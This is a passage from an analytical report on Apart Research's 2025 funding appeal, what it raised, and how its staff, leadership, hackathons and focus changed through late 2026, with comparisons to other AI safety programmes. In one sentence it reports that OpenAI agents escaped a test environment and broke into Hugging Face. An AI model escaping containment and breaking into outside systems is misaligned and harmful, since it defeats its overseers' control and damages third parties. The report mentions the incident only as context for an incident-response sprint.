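Such a study would measure what the Studio adds for people who have already done a Sprint, but not the effect of the Sprint itself, which could be larger. Of 13 people at the Bogotá site who answered a survey beforehand, nine had at most read about AI safety or taken a course, and only two had published work on it. People like this seem less likely than applicants to a selective fellowship to have reached the field by themselves.

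### What the programme leaders replied

A leader of MATS replied that MATS aims to get strong people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, including people who would have got there anyway. In its survey, 10 percent of former participants said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months. If advanced AI may arrive within a few years, as many in the field expect, a year gained now could be worth a lot. Marks's estimate for Apart is also a claim about time gained. The auditor agreed that speed mattered and said it is easy to measure by comparing how long people on either side of the cutoff take to find their first job.

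The same leader opposed choosing participants at random, because mentors at MATS volunteer their time and want to pick the people they work with, and because results can take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to the randomised trial another commenter had suggested, but not to looking up what happened to past applicants. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Funders may therefore know more about some programmes than the public does, though Kran complained that Coefficient Giving's reviews of Apart had been shallow.

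Staff at ML4Good, which also trains people for AI safety work, published their own impact assessment in response to the audit and said they would try to include a comparison group next time. One of them doubted that studying applicants who narrowly missed admission would reveal much, since a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, who are nowhere near the cutoff. The auditor answered that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points apply to Apart, where one person like Jawhar might matter more than dozens who write a single report.

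Several people argued that programmes help employers screen candidates. An employer that can see how candidates perform in a programme spends less time searching, even if the programme taught them nothing. Apart's open Sprints may be most useful for this, because METR could watch 168 people attempt the kind of work it needed before hiring any of them. The auditor accepted the point and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. Apart had placed about 30 people at just over 20 organisations, few enough to ask every organisation.

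## What the campaign raised and what followed, June 2025 to late 2026

Most of the first ten people to pledge money to Apart Research on Manifund had taken part in its programmes. Their pledges totalled $346 on 28 May 2025, when Eevee asked about Apart's finances. Jeremias Ferrao pledged the most, $60, and credited the hackathons and the Lab Fellowship with a first publication, at a workshop of a leading conference. Lucie Philippon, who pledged $20, had published for the first time through hackathon reports. Felix Michalak pledged $10 and knew of no other organisation that would help almost anyone serious about AI safety research, whatever their qualifications.

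Apart Research's appeal also drew praise from five people who pledged nothing. One of them, Eitán Sprejer, wrote that a weekend project gave newcomers something to show when they applied for research internships.

The average pledge was about $35. At that rate, Apart would have needed about 27,600 donors to reach its goal, nearly eight times the number of people who had ever joined a Sprint. The testimonials might persuade richer donors, but the people who wrote them could not keep Apart open with their own donations alone.

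### From $346 to $619,921

Apart posted updates on 7 and 17 June and extended the campaign from 30 June to 13 July. Its donation page then showed a total of $619,921, 65 percent of the goal and enough for about 7.8 months of the planned budget. About $131,000 came through Manifund. The other $489,000 or so must have come through other channels, which Apart had said its website total included.

Raising the Manifund share alone would have taken about 3,800 pledges the size of the early ones, so larger donors must have provided most of it. In Eevee's forum thread, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Kran mentioned earlier general support grants of $90,000 to $400,000. Two or three grants of that size could account for most of the money from outside Manifund.

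Apart later labeled the same $619,921 "Total funding for 2025". If that label is accurate, the figure includes the $161,280 that Open Philanthropy granted for hackathons in January, four months before the appeal. In that case, the campaign raised less than $459,000, enough for under six months of the planned budget, and Apart's income for the whole year was lower than the $680,000 it reported in May. If the $619,921 was all campaign money, Apart received at least $781,000 that year.

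Apart also announced that it had reached its first four milestones. The fourth sum in the Manifund appeal was the full $954,800, so Apart must have been using a different list. It may have counted Manifund's $10,000 minimum as the first milestone, followed by $120,000, $238,700 and $477,400. The $619,921 exceeds all four, but without the January grant it would be about $19,000 short of the fourth. This is slight evidence that the whole sum came from the campaign, unless Apart also counted earlier grants toward its milestones.

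Either way, Apart had avoided closing in June. It had not raised enough to run the organisation described in the appeal for a year.

### Kran, Seldon and the search for a chief executive

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, commented on the appeal while donors were still deciding. Apart Research thanked him for his support and explained that Kran, as chairman and interim chief executive, would look for his own replacement with help from the rest of the board and the remaining leadership team, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jaime Raldúa.

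According to the reply, Apart would keep to accessible research for the public good and to training people in mid-career, while Seldon, the for-profit organisation Kran was building, would help technology for securing advanced AI grow quickly. The reply described the two as "mission-aligned but distinctly scoped" efforts that would help each other.

There is a reasonable case for this division, since a Sprint project that could become a useful security product needs investors and customers more than a place at an academic workshop, and a charity is badly placed to help it find either. But donors had reason to ask about it, because Apart was short of money and needed a leader's full attention while its interim leader was starting a company that might want the same people and ideas. The reply set out no rules for how staff, projects or money could move between the two. Kran's long answer to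 Eevee had not mentioned Seldon, which a donor trying to judge Apart's future would have wanted to know about.

By November 2025 Apart was calling Kran its previous chief executive. Raldúa eventually took the post. He had joined the search as a member of the leadership team, and the May appeal had listed him as a research engineer. Appointing him was quick and cheap, and gave the job to someone who knew the programmes. But Apart did not gain an outsider with established donor relationships, which it seems to have needed, judging by Kran's own list of mistakes.

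In its reply to Chen, Apart also promised more frequent Sprints, quarterly research workshops, closer attention to whether its academic work had direct effects, and a new internal structure. The Sprints grew most visibly.

### Half the staff and a larger hackathon

In November 2025 Apart Research had about four full-time staff, half the number in its May budget. The cut made the campaign money last much longer. At the average salary in the appeal, four people would cost $345,600 a year. With the budget's other costs unchanged, the total would be about $609,000. If all $619,921 was new money, it could fund the smaller Apart for a year.

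That same month Apart held what it called the biggest AI safety hackathon so far, with over 1,000 participants. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, partnered on the event and co-hosted sites in London and San Francisco. Fifteen local groups took part in person. Sponsors, including BlueDot and Halcyon Futures, provided more than $20,000 in prizes.

Four people could run a very large Sprint because others supplied much of what it needed. Apart wrote that it could double or triple the number of participants at a hackathon for little extra money. It now priced a new hackathon for at least 300 people at $12,500, or at most about $42 a person, compared with $67 in May.

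The later steps of the pipeline were harder to expand. Apart said it was at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. It asked for $90,000 to hire another project manager for the Studio and the fellowship, $100,000 for an engineer to help with research, and $80,000 for someone to publicise the results. Those three posts would have brought the staff to seven, nearly as many people as Apart had tried to keep in May.

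Donors could still have reasonably preferred this smaller organisation, because it reached more people with half the payroll and had helped one of its teams win £60,000 in research funding from the UK AI Security Institute. But reaching people had always cost Apart relatively little. Most of the work was in the Studio and the fellowship, and Apart now had too few staff for them.

### What Apart had become by late 2026

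Apart Research's late-2026 description of itself, *About*, names eight staff, the same number the appeal had budgeted for. At the salaries in that appeal, they would cost about $690,000 a year, more than the campaign raised. Apart had therefore found substantial money since the campaign, and it was advertising for more staff.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 full-time budgeted | about 4 full-time | 8 named |
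| Sprint participants since 2022 | over 3,500 | over 5,000 | over 8,700 |
| Sprint projects since 2022 | not given in the appeal | 485 | over 1,700 |
| Fellows since the start | 105 | 105 | over 100 |

About 18 months after the appeal, most of the staff had changed. Of the six team members it had named, only Raldúa was still on the staff, and Hoelscher-Obermaier had become an adviser. The others may have left for better jobs, which would be a respectable outcome for an organisation that helps people into the field. Still, Apart had asked donors to prevent the loss of a team built over two and a half years. The campaign preserved the organisation and its Sprints, but almost all of that team had left.

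Apart's work had also changed, and it now presented itself first as a developer of research and tests on harmful manipulation by advanced AI, and second as an organisation that trains people. Five of the eight staff were research scientists or engineers. Jerome Wynne had built tests at the UK AI Security Institute, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi had advised the European Commission on the EU AI Act. One person coordinated the Sprints and another, Sprejer, led the fellowship. Sprejer had gone from writing a testimonial to running the programme, which is a small success for the pipeline, though the job was at Apart itself.

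The new focus looks like a concession to funders, of the kind Kran had argued against in 2025. It may also reflect Apart's strengths, since DarkBench, its best-known paper, was about manipulation. Akash Kundu, who worked on that paper, is now one of Apart's evaluations engineers. Specialising in what it does best often makes an organisation easier to fund, and both motives probably played a part.

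The fellowship may have changed even more. In 2025 it was part-time and remote, so people could do it alongside a job. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a 2026 listing for the Apart Fellowship in San Francisco and Berlin, describes six to eight weeks of full-time, in-person research with remote mentoring from experts. Few people with a job and a family can commit to that, so the format would suit students and people between jobs better than the experienced engineers Kran had wanted to reach. Apart also offers fellowships with partners, however, so this format may be only one of several.

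The listing gives no amount, but it shows that Foresight, an early supporter missing from the list of funders in the year before the appeal, was involved with Apart again, and that this involvement was with a particular programme.

Sprints continued to grow. In September 2026 Apart and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, held a weekend sprint on responding to AI incidents, two months after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sprint drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, according to *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), an account by one of the judges. The number of entries was nearly half the number of projects Apart had counted in its first three years.

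That is about four sign-ups per entry. Apart's totals since November 2025 give a similar ratio if they include the 1,000 or so people whose projects were unfinished then. Apart may be counting everyone who signs up as a participant. If so, the 8,700 include many who never submitted anything.

More entries also make selection harder. The organisers asked judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. If each judge reads eight reports, it takes about 29 judges to read all 234 entries once. Schipper checked the scores for consistency with a script and found that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level between the first report and the last. Such drift could decide who gets further help. Assigning several judges to each report would reduce the problem but take more hours, paid or unpaid.

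The Global South hackathon in 2026 took Sprints to places with fewer established AI safety groups, including Bogotá. The first-time organiser there had support from Raldúa and the Sprint coordinator, Kamil Alaa, and found mentors, judges and local helpers. Afterwards the organiser wanted to do the work full-time and asked funders for help, because nobody was paid to keep the community together between events.

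In November Apart held another Sprint, on groups of AI agents that work together. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) lists it as open to participants online and in person. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) announces one for 11 to 13 December on how to tell whether an AI agent is acting on its own or being steered by people. By then Apart had also added a programme called Grand Challenges, for research on difficult open problems.

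### Who else got money

Other talent programmes were in difficulty too. Arkose, which holds calls with senior researchers to help them move into AI safety, warned that it might close unless it raised $200,000. Together with its remaining funds, that would pay for another year and 300 to 800 calls. Arkose asked supporters for pledges and promised to collect them only if they were enough to keep it running. This protected donors better than Apart's $10,000 minimum, but an appeal that fell short would raise nothing. AI Safety Camp has also had to appeal to the public for money.

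Other organizations raised far more. By late 2026, BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million, and Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups and matches newcomers with research mentors, had raised $50 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR AI obtained its commitments in 2025, for both research and training. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and SFF, which had both funded Apart. In SFF's 2024 round, FAR AI had received only about 30 percent more than Apart.

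These sums are not directly comparable, because FAR AI's were commitments, which may cover several years, and much of the money was for its own research. But $30 million is more than 30 times Apart's full goal, so a general lack of money cannot explain the whole difference.

Timing partly explains the shortfall. LTFF's managers described funding as scarce in December 2024, but by August 2026 they wrote that other funders had moved into the field. Kran said that cuts to American science funding had also sent more academics to the same donors. Apart needed cash by June 2025, and a grant approved that autumn would have come too late to save its team. Its return to eight staff is consistent with more money becoming available later.

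Personal contacts may explain more. Kran wrote that some new funding went mainly to people close to particular wealthy donors, and that Apart missed some of it because the organization was spread around the world and had little presence in the San Francisco Bay Area. This explanation is convenient for Kran, since it attributes the missed funding to Apart's location rather than its results, but it is consistent with how few people made decisions about Apart's earlier grants. Apart's board now includes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in Berkeley, which may help with such contacts.

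A commenter in Eevee's thread suggested another reason might be that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend less on people early in their careers and more on those further along. Kran replied that Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any support, though he found it hard to tell why it had not supported Apart's growth. He had already objected to the idea that Apart mainly served undergraduates.

The grants do not fit the commenter's guess well. Arkose worked with senior researchers and still faced closure, while BlueDot and Kairos raised tens of millions of dollars for programmes that mostly serve newcomers. Open Philanthropy's own grant to Apart in January 2025 paid for hackathons, the part of Apart's work most open to beginners. If Open Philanthropy had thought the field needed fewer beginners, funding the fellowship would have been more natural.

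A stronger version of the argument is that the field has plenty of capable beginners but too few people who can supervise them, manage projects or lead new organisations. Apart's experience supports this. Thousands of people joined its Sprints in 2025 while its number of fellows stayed at 105, and one of the three posts it wanted to fill that November was a project manager for the Studio and the fellowship. On this view, another thousand sign-ups would add little by themselves. A project manager could help some of the people already waiting become researchers, and a few of them might later supervise others, but Apart had found that kind of salary the hardest to fund.
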